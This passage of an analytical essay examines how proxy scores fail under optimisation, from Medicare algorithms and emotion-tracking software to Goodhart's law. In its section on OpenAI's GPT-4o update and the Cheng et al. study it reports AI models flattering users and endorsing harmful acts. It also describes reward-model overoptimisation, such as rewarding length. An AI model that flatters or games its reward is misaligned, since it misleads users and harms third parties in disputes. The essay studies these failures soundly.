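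The figures do not show that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make decisions about admission, and that an internal presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. The denial rates above are for admission, whereas the algorithm mainly forecasts the length of a stay. In 2021 the company also tested a separate tool for sorting requests, and meeting minutes record faster reviews and more denials. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. If that is correct, the tool made the decisions more accurate. The Senate staff called the pattern troubling whether software or people had produced it, which suggests that they could not tell which had.

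Shorter care is not always worse. The Senate report cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than other Medicare patients and did as well or better. However, such studies mostly rely on data from 2018 or earlier.

Better evidence on wrongful denials comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers denied 11% of those they handled themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

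That 97% is not an error rate, because across all 19 insurers patients or their doctors appealed against only 18% of denials, and they presumably picked the stronger cases. The Paragon Health Institute, which defends this kind of review, argues from similar figures that most denials must be sound because nobody appeals against them, and that most reversals only correct missing paperwork. But people also let wrong decisions stand because they are ill or don't know that they can challenge them.

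An independent review of a sample of denials avoids both problems. The inspector general reviewed a sample from 2019, across all kinds of care in Medicare Advantage, and found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's rules. That is far below 97%, but it would still mean about 85,000 wrongly refused requests in a year.

If the reported 1% target is accurate, nH Predict is mainly a case of a proxy that fails under pressure, because a forecast that might have helped a hospital plan its beds became a standard for staff to meet. The courts have not yet decided whether that happened. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, and his estate sued in November 2023. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that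 the company did not cover the later care and denies nearly every other substantive allegation.

Federal law has already ruled out several of the claims. The remaining ones depend on the contract, in which the insurer said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over documents on what nH Predict's developers wanted it to achieve and how managers evaluated and paid the staff who used it. Those documents should help to settle whether the company used the forecast as a target. UnitedHealth says the claim that the algorithm makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise", and the court left that argument for later.

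The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, but its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September moved one deadline and invited proposals to extend others.

### WISeR and payment for savings

Unlike a forecast of days, a figure for money saved contains no information about the patient. The Senate report describes how another insurer, CVS, judged its reviews by savings. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company felt it should deny. In 2022 CVS also shelved a plan to review fewer requests, because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward". An insurer that wanted only to use its reviewers' time well would have counted fewer reviews as progress. CVS said that its software could not issue final denials.

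The US government is now testing savings-based payment in traditional Medicare, the part it runs itself, through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI and clinical reviewers to check requests for services that officials consider prone to overuse or fraud. Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* gives skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis as examples. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has published goals for the pilot that include directing money to care that improves patients' well-being and reducing care they don't need.

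CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how the companies earn their money. Doctors can ask for approval before they provide a service. If the company refuses because the request does not meet Medicare's rules, CMS calculates the company's payment from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it and earns a share of the averted spending if it denies the claim.

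Suppose the average is $10,000 and the calculation leaves the company with $1,000 for a refusal. It gets nothing for an approval, although both take work. The company earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges as from a right one. It also earns more by refusing an expensive service than a cheaper one, even if the cheaper one is more wasteful.

CMS has included safeguards against this. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company bears the cost of each resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, so it has a reason to get the first decision right. If a later decision overturns the refusal, the company loses the payment. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones and can remove a company from the pilot.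 The Paragon Health Institute adds that WISeR excludes emergency services and asks for no documents that traditional Medicare doesn't already require.

How well this works will depend largely on how many wrong refusals come to light. If doctors and patients challenged them only as often as patients challenged nursing-facility denials in 2024, and won as often, the company would lose its payment for about 17 in every 100:

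0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

On average, then, a wrong refusal would still earn the company about $830 of its $1,000. The actual figure should be lower, because resubmitting a form is easier than appealing and people probably challenge wrong refusals more often than right ones. Audits would reduce it further. Still, *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns of a risk of denials and compares the arrangement with the one Medicare used for its Recovery Audit Contractors.

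Averted spending is a weak measure because it counts refusals of useful and useless care alike until somebody corrects the record. Paying companies a share of it adds pressure to refuse care. The pilot has to test whether the safeguards can contain that pressure, which can't be judged from total savings. Those savings may not be large at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* projects a modest effect in the first year, partly because most of the spending at stake goes on skin substitutes, where rising prices drive much of the growth and prior approval has no direct effect on prices.

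Comparing refusal rates between groups would be more useful. In the inspector general's 2024 data, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing care to 40% of the nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of other patients who did. The difference may have a good medical reason, because residents already live somewhere with nurses. To find out, clinicians with no stake in the outcome would have to review a sample of refusals from both groups, including some that nobody appealed.

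## Choosing a measure of harmony: displayed emotion, quiet and approval

The housing office's page of aims also includes calm, civil dealings between tenants and staff. Repairs can be tracked by invoice and date, but there is no such record of calm, so a harmony score has to be built from indirect signs. These are usually how people look or sound, how rarely they complain, and how highly they rate the service. All of them are easy to collect, but they can improve while people are getting on worse.

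### Reading faces at work

A few years ago an executive at WeWork, which rents out shared offices, told a reporter that the company might track the moods of people working there, using cameras to watch their faces and possibly listening devices to analyse their voices. The plan never took off, but WeWork already had a prototype. According to a 2026 column in The Irish Times, an uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high score.

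The prototype apparently recorded little more than the shape of a person's mouth. This was a poor measure of how people felt, even before anyone had a reason to game it, because people also smile when they are embarrassed or when their boss makes a joke, and someone happily absorbed in work may not smile all morning. If the score had counted towards anything, forcing a smile would have been the easiest way to raise it.

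The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises an article by the journalist Ellen Cushing that describes several similar products now on sale. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices, and the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs that can measure heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Cushing ran a program called MorphCast during a meeting with her boss. It rated her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". A manager who received that reading could check it only by asking her, which doesn't require the program.

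Many of these products rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that there are six basic emotions, each with its own typical expression. Other researchers have criticised the theory for decades as too simple and poorly supported. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Cushing quotes, says that tones of voice and movements of the face and body "don't have inherent emotional meaning", because what they mean depends on the situation. She notes that angry people in the United States scowl only about 35% of the time.

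That figure is worse for a scowl detector than it may seem. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 are angry. If 35% of the angry workers scowl, the camera can find 35 of them and will miss 65. Suppose also that one in ten of the other 900 is scowling, because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. That makes another 90 scowls:

35 ÷ (35 + 90) = 28%

Even a camera that recognised every scowl would therefore be wrong about nearly three in four of the workers it labelled as angry. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but in a real office the camera's accuracy would depend just as much on the actual rate, which a company buying the software is unlikely to know.

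A scowling worker in this example is still almost three times as likely to be angry as a worker picked at random. That might be enough to notice that a whole department looks different from last month, but it isn't enough to decide which workers to speak to about their attitude.

The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. In a study by Lauren Rhue, emotion-recognition software rated Black NBA players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. A firm that ranked its staff by such a score would mark some people down for their faces, and telling them to smile more would not necessarily help.

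### Burger King's Patty

Software can track particular words without inferring anyone's feelings. Patty is a voice assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, that speaks to Burger King employees through their headsets. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported that the company was trying it in 500 American restaurants. Much of what it does is routine, such as telling staff how to make a dish or warning the manager when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke. It can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and report this to managers.

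Burger King told Durbin that Patty is a coaching tool. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company said, and it called the key words one of many signals that help managers understand service and recognise good work. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes a harsher system that listens to every drive-through conversation and scores workers on their friendliness. The company's statement describes what it intends, but a manager who can see how often staff say the words can still compare one shift with another. If only one person is at the window on a quiet shift, that comparison could amount to scoring an individual.

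Elsewhere in the industry, chains already score individual employees. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main into technology that chains such as Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King are using or testing. Some of the systems produce scores and rankings that can affect an employee's hours, discipline and job security. Workers complain that the systems overlook what is happening in the restaurant and set unrealistic expectations. The summary does not specify which chain's system does what, so it can't settle the disagreement about Patty.

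Counting polite words is easier to verify than reading faces, because anyone can check the count against a recording. But it measures only a small part of hospitality. An employee who realises she has handed over the wrong order and runs across the car park after an allergic customer gets no credit for doing so. Once the count matters, the easiest response is to say all three phrases to every driver, including one who has waited twenty minutes for a cold burger and would rather have an apology.

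Cushing worries most about a future in which the software works. Workers would then have a second job, "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". This is emotional labour, sociologists' term for the effort of producing the feelings or expressions that a job demands. If the software became accurate enough to tell a forced smile from a relaxed one, workers would still have to do this work, but more convincingly.

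### The case for watching the mood, and the European ban

In *ИИ берет контроль на себя*, a report for the Russian news organisation Kommersant, Kryuchkov interviewed several people in business who favour these tools. One argues that an employer is entitled to the standard of behaviour it agreed with its staff, and that a single careless employee can do a company real harm. Another says that many Russian bank employees wear badges with microphones, and that people accept criticism more easily from a machine that identifies the day and the mistake than from a boss. A third wants a person to check whatever the software flags, because the algorithms make "quite a lot" of errors.

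Measuring displayed emotion may also help employees. A team heading for burnout may start to write shorter, flatter messages well before anybody resigns, and an annual survey could miss the change. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reports that software reading a company's email and chat can flag a drop in a team's tone. Anna Tavis of New York University told Green that surveys are noisy, one-off snapshots and that data from everyday communication will replace much of what they do.

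But the software can't show whether the tone fell because of the workload, a bad manager or a reorganisation, and each needs a different remedy. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, therefore advises employers to combine the software with direct questions and commit to acting on the answers. In survey research that Green cites, 71% of employees said their organisation shared survey results, but only 59% said it drew up action plans and 51% said anything had improved.

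An early warning also depends on people having no reason to hide how they feel. If the tone of their messages goes into their appraisals, exhausted employees have the most to gain from sounding cheerful, and the software will miss the people it was supposed to help. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies quoted by The Irish Times, similarly thinks that cameras tracking expressions could be useful as long as employers don't use them for "negative feedback". He expects less resistance where workers help decide how an employer uses the cameras.

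The European Union is stricter. Its AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't assume that a burnout monitor qualifies for the medical exception just because burnout is bad for people. MorphCast responded to the ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Decoder.

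The United States has no equivalent ban, but some states require notice. Since May 2022, New York employers who monitor email or internet use have had to tell employees in writing beforehand. Green adds that whether this covers a tool that analyses chat messages depends on what the tool collects. Neither kind of rule would do much to protect the housing office's tenants, who are not its employees.

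### Petition counts in China

An institution can also judge harmony by how few complaints it receives. The housing assistant could lower that number by wearing tenants down, and officials with more power can stop people from complaining. In the 2000s, China's central government gave local officials strong reasons to keep such a number low, and researchers have described in detail what the officials did.

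Chinese citizens with a grievance against local officials can petition higher authorities, and some take their case to Beijing. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) describes a surge of petitions that began in the summer of 2003 and lasted three years. Police officials estimated that, for much of that time, about a quarter of a million people were seeking a hearing. The petitions were a nuisance to the government but also a source of information, because the system was meant to help central leaders monitor local officials.

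Petitioning through the proper procedure often achieved nothing. In 2004 four people from Hanyuan county in Sichuan went to Beijing to seek compensation for families displaced by a dam. They visited 23 ministries in nearly two weeks and received one formal reply, from a ministry that said the matter was outside its jurisdiction. They went home and started a large protest that eventually turned violent. Other petitioners stayed in the capital, where they wore shirts marked with the character for "wronged", climbed lamp posts in Tiananmen Square and in some cases set themselves on fire. The authorities called such acts "non-normal" petitioning.

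In September 2004 the authorities opened a holding centre called Majialou on the edge of Beijing. Police bused non-normal petitioners there, and officials from each petitioner's home area had to collect them. At first some officials ignored the instruction or let the petitioners go as soon as they left the building. Later that year a central committee began sending out a monthly ranking of every province by its number of non-normal cases at Majialou. A bad ranking could hurt a provincial leader's chances of promotion, so nearly every province began to rank its prefectures, the next level down, by petitions registered in Beijing. The prefectures then put pressure on the counties. In 2006 central directives made the control of non-normal petitioning a "hard target", with penalties that ranged from a smaller bonus to dismissal and prosecution.

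Some local officials worked hard to settle cases, as the government presumably hoped. When petitioners wanted money, many officials began with threats or force and later offered a little compensation if the petitioner agreed to stop petitioning for good. Counties assigned troublesome petitioners to individual officials, who signed contracts to bring them back from Beijing and keep them from returning. Local authorities also bribed staff at the national petition bureau to delete registrations, which improved the figures without anyone having to deal with the petitioner.

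The surge in petitions began to recede in late 2006 and was largely over by late 2008. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to efforts by central and local authorities to contain petitioners. Containing petitioners does not settle their grievances, but anyone who looked only at the petition count would have concluded that the country had become more harmonious.

Their evidence comes from interviews and official documents, so it shows what officials did but not how often they chose each method. It also includes the officials' side. Some petitioners made demands that nobody could meet. One former soldier had injured his legs falling off a roof while spying on women in a shower room. He claimed to have been on duty, and threatened to leave for Beijing whenever he needed money. A county party secretary accepted the petition bureau's estimate that 80% of petitioners were reasonable, but asked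 what he was supposed to do about the other 20%. Force worked on both groups, and a county chief lost as much in the ranking for a man with a ridiculous demand as for a family whose home had been demolished.

The rankings also made the petitions a less reliable source of information. Central leaders wanted to know which local officials were mistreating people, but the rankings gave those officials a reason to keep petitions from arriving. A county whose officials abused residents and caught them at the railway station could rank above one whose officials let petitioners travel.

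Officials can also keep the peace by gentler means. *Maintaining Social Stability without Solving Problems* (Hou, 2019) describes the emotional labour that junior officials at a Beijing petition bureau perform to defuse dissent. The housing assistant does something similar when it apologises to ten cold tenants by their first names. Hou observed only one bureau, so the study can't show how common the practice is, but it does show that officials can calm people down without software and without solving their problems.

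The housing office could make its complaint count more useful by comparing it with the faults found in its own inspections. Suppose it inspects 100 flats in each of two years and finds 20 faults each time. Tenants had reported 15 of the 20 in the first year, but only six in the second. Complaints have fallen by 60% although the flats are in the same condition, because the share of faults that tenants report has dropped from 75% to 30%. A manager who saw only the fall in complaints would be pleased. If complaints rose after the office shortened its form, that would probably be good news.

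### Civility scores

Websites can produce quiet by scoring comments for civility and hiding those that score badly. Suppose the housing office opens a tenants' forum with such a filter. The filter scores a comment's wording rather than its intention, so "I do hope your family finds somewhere more suitable to live" would probably pass, while "the bloody lift's broken again" might not.

Dialect makes this worse. Some of the tenants may greet their friends with words that other people use as insults. If the people who labelled the comments for the filter's training did not know that, they will have marked the greetings as abuse, and the filter will repeat their mistake. Imagine 1,000 harmless comments, of which 900 come from tenants who write much as the labellers do and 100 from tenants who don't. The filter wrongly hides 2% of the first group's comments and 20% of the second group's:

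900 × 0.02 = 18

100 × 0.20 = 20

The office could report that its filter was right about 96.2% of the 1,000 comments. Yet the filter removed one in five comments from the smaller group, which wrote only a tenth of the comments but accounts for more than half of the mistakes. People who keep losing their comments will either learn to write like the majority or leave. The forum's average civility score will rise in both cases, giving the office no reason to investigate.

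### How user ratings helped to make ChatGPT a flatterer

Asking people whether they are satisfied seems fairer than watching their faces or counting their complaints, because they can answer for themselves. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT, where users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and users soon found that it agreed with nearly everything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

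OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

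A small invented example shows how a new signal can do this even though the old one is still there. A user asks whether to give up his job to sell an invention that doesn't work. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The training adds the two signals together, with a weight w on the thumbs:

reward = (1 − w) × main + w × thumbs

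With w at 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.80 and the flattering reply 0.66. With w at 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking flips even though nobody has told the system that flattery is good, and the main signal still scores the honest reply higher by the same margin. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the figures over their impression. It now calls that the wrong decision.

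By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when quantitative results are good.

This is OpenAI's own account, which it describes as an early assessment. OpenAI blames a combination of changes, so user ratings were probably only part of the cause. The A/B test was still a weak check, because if users tend to approve of flattery, asking a few more of them whether they approve will repeat the mistake.

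OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually harms the user, as it would the inventor, but it may do little when the advice harms somebody else instead.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested that kind of advice. They first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average the models did so 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that each writer was at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51%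 of the posts. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disagreed with it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

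| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right, after flattery | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, after flattery | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, at about one point on the scale for being in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. That is still a lot for one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those the AI had flattered.

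Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and, in the live chats, were 13% more willing to return to it for similar questions. An A/B test comparing the two models on ratings and repeat use would therefore probably have favoured the flattering one, as OpenAI's did.

In one of the first two experiments, the researchers varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written it. Neither change significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An institution is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by giving its chatbot a cooler tone or labelling it clearly as AI.

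The experiments measured what people said they would do after one session, not what they later did. They compared flattery only with disagreement, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap may come from the critical model making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who refused to apologise may not have owed an apology. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts.

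Even so, the person on the other side of the quarrel gave no rating in any of the experiments, and a thumbs-up button likewise records only the view of the person who asked. Suppose two tenants of the housing office fall out over loud music and each asks the assistant about it. It tells the one upstairs that he is entitled to relax in his own home, and the one downstairs that she has been remarkably patient. Both give it a thumbs-up. The office records 100% approval, even though each neighbour is now surer than before that the other should back down.

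The office would learn more by asking both neighbours after three weeks whether they can sleep and are speaking to each other. Those answers take longer to collect than a thumbs-up, but the assistant would do badly on them if it had only told each neighbour what they wanted to hear.

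## How a measure fails when it is pushed

A score can track a goal for years and stop tracking it once a system starts to optimise the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, but it helps to know which ones an office is facing. For example, a more precise score greatly reduces regressional failure but does hardly anything to stop a contractor from gaming the formula.

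For the next few examples, suppose the housing assistant drafts several replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score. The score is a prediction of how much the reply will help the tenant.

### Regressional failure: the best score is partly luck

Every reply has a true value to the tenant, which nobody can see, and the score is that value plus an error:

score = value + error

Suppose the error is too high as often as it is too low, and has nothing to do with the value. Suppose also that value and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the value and E is the variance of the error, then:

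expected value above average = score above average × V ÷ (V + E)

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half. The office should therefore expect a reply that scores 20 points above average to be only 10 points above average in value, with the other 10 points due to luck. This happens even when nobody has cheated and the score is right on average, because choosing replies with high scores also favours replies whose errors raised their scores.

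Choosing from more drafts widens the gap between score and value. If value and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring of ten drafts will score about 22 points above average, but its value will be only about 11 above average. The best-scoring of 500 will score about 43 above average, and its value will be between 21 and 22 above. The score now overstates the value by more, but the tenant gets a better reply. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with observing that in this case, choosing the highest score is still the best way to get a high value. Regressional failure alone therefore gives the office less value than the scores suggest, but doesn't harm its tenants.

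Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest kind to beat, because the office can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to mark down a high score. These claims are compatible because marking the score down gives the office an unbiased forecast but doesn't recover the missing 10 points.

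The correction can also change which option scores highest if some scores are much noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates are typically off by $2, and five that would each lose $20, whose estimates are typically off by $100. Choosing the highest estimate picks a bad action about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five noisy estimates is usually far too high. At the housing office, the noisy estimates would be for kinds of reply it has seldom sent. It should lower those estimates more than the others, but this works only if it has a fair idea of how noisy each one is.

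### Extremal failure: outside the range anyone has seen

The assistant's score is based on past cases, but a strong search will favour replies unlike any of them. Suppose the office has sent tenants zero, one or two updates during a repair, and recorded benefits of 0, 9 and 16 points. A straight line fits these figures well, at about 8 points per update. But the true benefit of n updates is 10n − n², which peaks at five updates and then falls, probably because further messages annoy the tenant. At twelve updates, the straight line predicts a benefit of 96 points, but the true benefit is −24.

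Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The simple formula was nearly right within the old range because the term it left out was small there. Optimisation then moved the office into a range where that term is large. A few trials with four, six and eight updates would have exposed the mistake.

The other version, a change in regime, is harder to fix, because even a formula that is exactly right for the observed range can fail when a different process takes over. Wind speed, for example, depends on height differently above the atmosphere's boundary layer than within it. The housing office might find that repairs stayed just as good whenever it cut the wait, from fourteen days down to three, because it saved the time by planning better routes. But better routes can't get the wait below a day. To do that, the office would have to send whoever is free, including people who aren't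 qualified to work on gas.

*Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. Marking down high scores by a fixed fraction doesn't help if higher scores have come to mean less of what people value.

### Causal failure: moving the score without moving the goal

An office can suffer both of these failures just by selecting among options. Causal failure comes from intervening in the world, and can happen even if the office understands every relationship perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies.

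In the housing office's old records, tenants with warm flats tend to write kind messages because the warmth makes them feel looked after. When the assistant soothes a tenant whose flat is cold, it makes her feel looked after without fixing the heating. Her tone then depends on the assistant's manners and no longer indicates whether her flat is warm.

The assistant could also change the score directly. Suppose it translates messages for staff, the software rates the translations, and the tuning process favours translations that leave out the swearing. The harmony score then rises even though neither the tenants' feelings nor their flats have changed. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of manipulation to a teacher altering pupils' grades.

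A measure can also become useless because the policy based on it worked. This can happen when the score and the goal share a cause. Suppose that tenants with a plumber booked within the week write kindly and also soon have warm flats. The office notices this and books a plumber within the week for everyone. Tenants are better off, but any remaining differences in tone are mostly due to temperament. The office can no longer use the score to find cold flats, and it has little reason to push the score higher.

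A reward model, trained on human judgements to score another model's answers, can go wrong in the same way. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are often long, so the reward model learns to give credit for length. Selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. The office can look for such features in advance by asking, for each thing that raises its score, whether changing that thing alone would make the flat any warmer.

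### Adversarial failure: people with goals of their own

Suppose the office announces that it will renew repair contracts according to the tone of tenants' messages. A contractor can then win renewal without doing better repairs, by bidding for the blocks where people are already cheerful and leaving the damp tower to its rivals. Its scores are genuine, but the office will renew its contract for the wrong reason. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this under Campbell's law, because the contractor chooses its actions knowing how the office will later choose contractors.

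The office can also create the motive by paying for results. This is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to claim it, and the country ended up with more snakes. If the housing office pays £60 for every mould treatment, a contractor earns more by painting over the mould each autumn than by mending the leak behind it.

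A more accurate formula won't end this, since the contractor can read the new formula too. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said its experiments probably did not capture adversarial failure, because the models were too weak to manipulate a score strategically. It warned that its findings might not hold for models that could.

### Paying for part of a job

An accurate score can still do damage because of what it leaves out. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the tasks compete for her time and she earns a bonus for a measured one, she gives up some of that bonus when she spends time on the others.

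The housing office's repairs coordinator might spend five hours a day booking visits and three phoning tenants to check that earlier repairs have held. She closes four cases per hour of booking. If the office introduces a bonus of £2 per closed case, each hour on the phone costs her £8 in lost bonuses, so she moves two hours from phoning to booking. Bookings rise by 40% and checks fall by two-thirds, though she may be as conscientious as before.

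Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task accurately. This depends on the worker doing a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus. If the coordinator would do almost nothing on a fixed wage, a bonus might still be worthwhile. The employer can also split the job, so that one person books visits for a bonus and another makes the calls for a fixed wage. Then nobody has a reason to cut back on calls to earn the bonus.

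### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

A machine, like a person, has limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that knows about only some of them. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and variety are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's target.

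Suppose the four attributes of the housing office's service are speed, civility, warmth and honesty. None can fall below zero, and the value of the service is their sum. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Squaring makes each additional point of an attribute use more resources than the one before. The office gives the assistant a proxy objective that adds up only speed and civility.

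All four attributes start at 4, so the value is 16. The squares add up to 64, which leaves some resources unused. The assistant uses these first and then takes resources from warmth and honesty.

| Speed and civility, each | Warmth and honesty, each | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5.83 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
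| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises the value to 19.7, close to the maximum of 20 that any allocation could achieve. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the value falls. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding about 0.14 to the proxy and lowering the value by almost 2. A manager who saw only the proxy column would see steady progress with slightly diminishing returns.

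Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem proves that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum there. Suppose the proxy includes speed but not warmth, and the final state has more than the minimum warmth. The assistant could reduce warmth a little without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase speed. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. This requires the proxy to increase with each attribute it includes, and every attribute to use up resources.

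The first theorem does not show that the final state is bad, because the missing attributes might hardly matter. The second theorem shows that, for any level of value, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring value down to that level or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses.

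This guarantee holds exactly when the model meets a condition called compactness. For any given amount of value, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least that amount must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that the resources don't allow or that is worth less than that amount. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it holds if the value an attribute adds per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. For example, a flat can always be made hotter, but beyond some temperature nobody wants the extra heat.

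### Updating the proxy before it fails

The simplest solution the same paper offers is to stop the assistant from changing the attributes it isn't measuring. With warmth and honesty fixed at 4, the housing example ends in the second row of the table, at 19.7. Fixing attributes this way is difficult in practice because somebody has to protect many things that nobody has written down.

Changing the proxy as circumstances change can work better than keeping it fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resource. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1 ÷ 2s. In the second row, sensitivity is about 0.086 for speed and 0.125 for warmth, so the next hour of work would add more value if it went to warmth.

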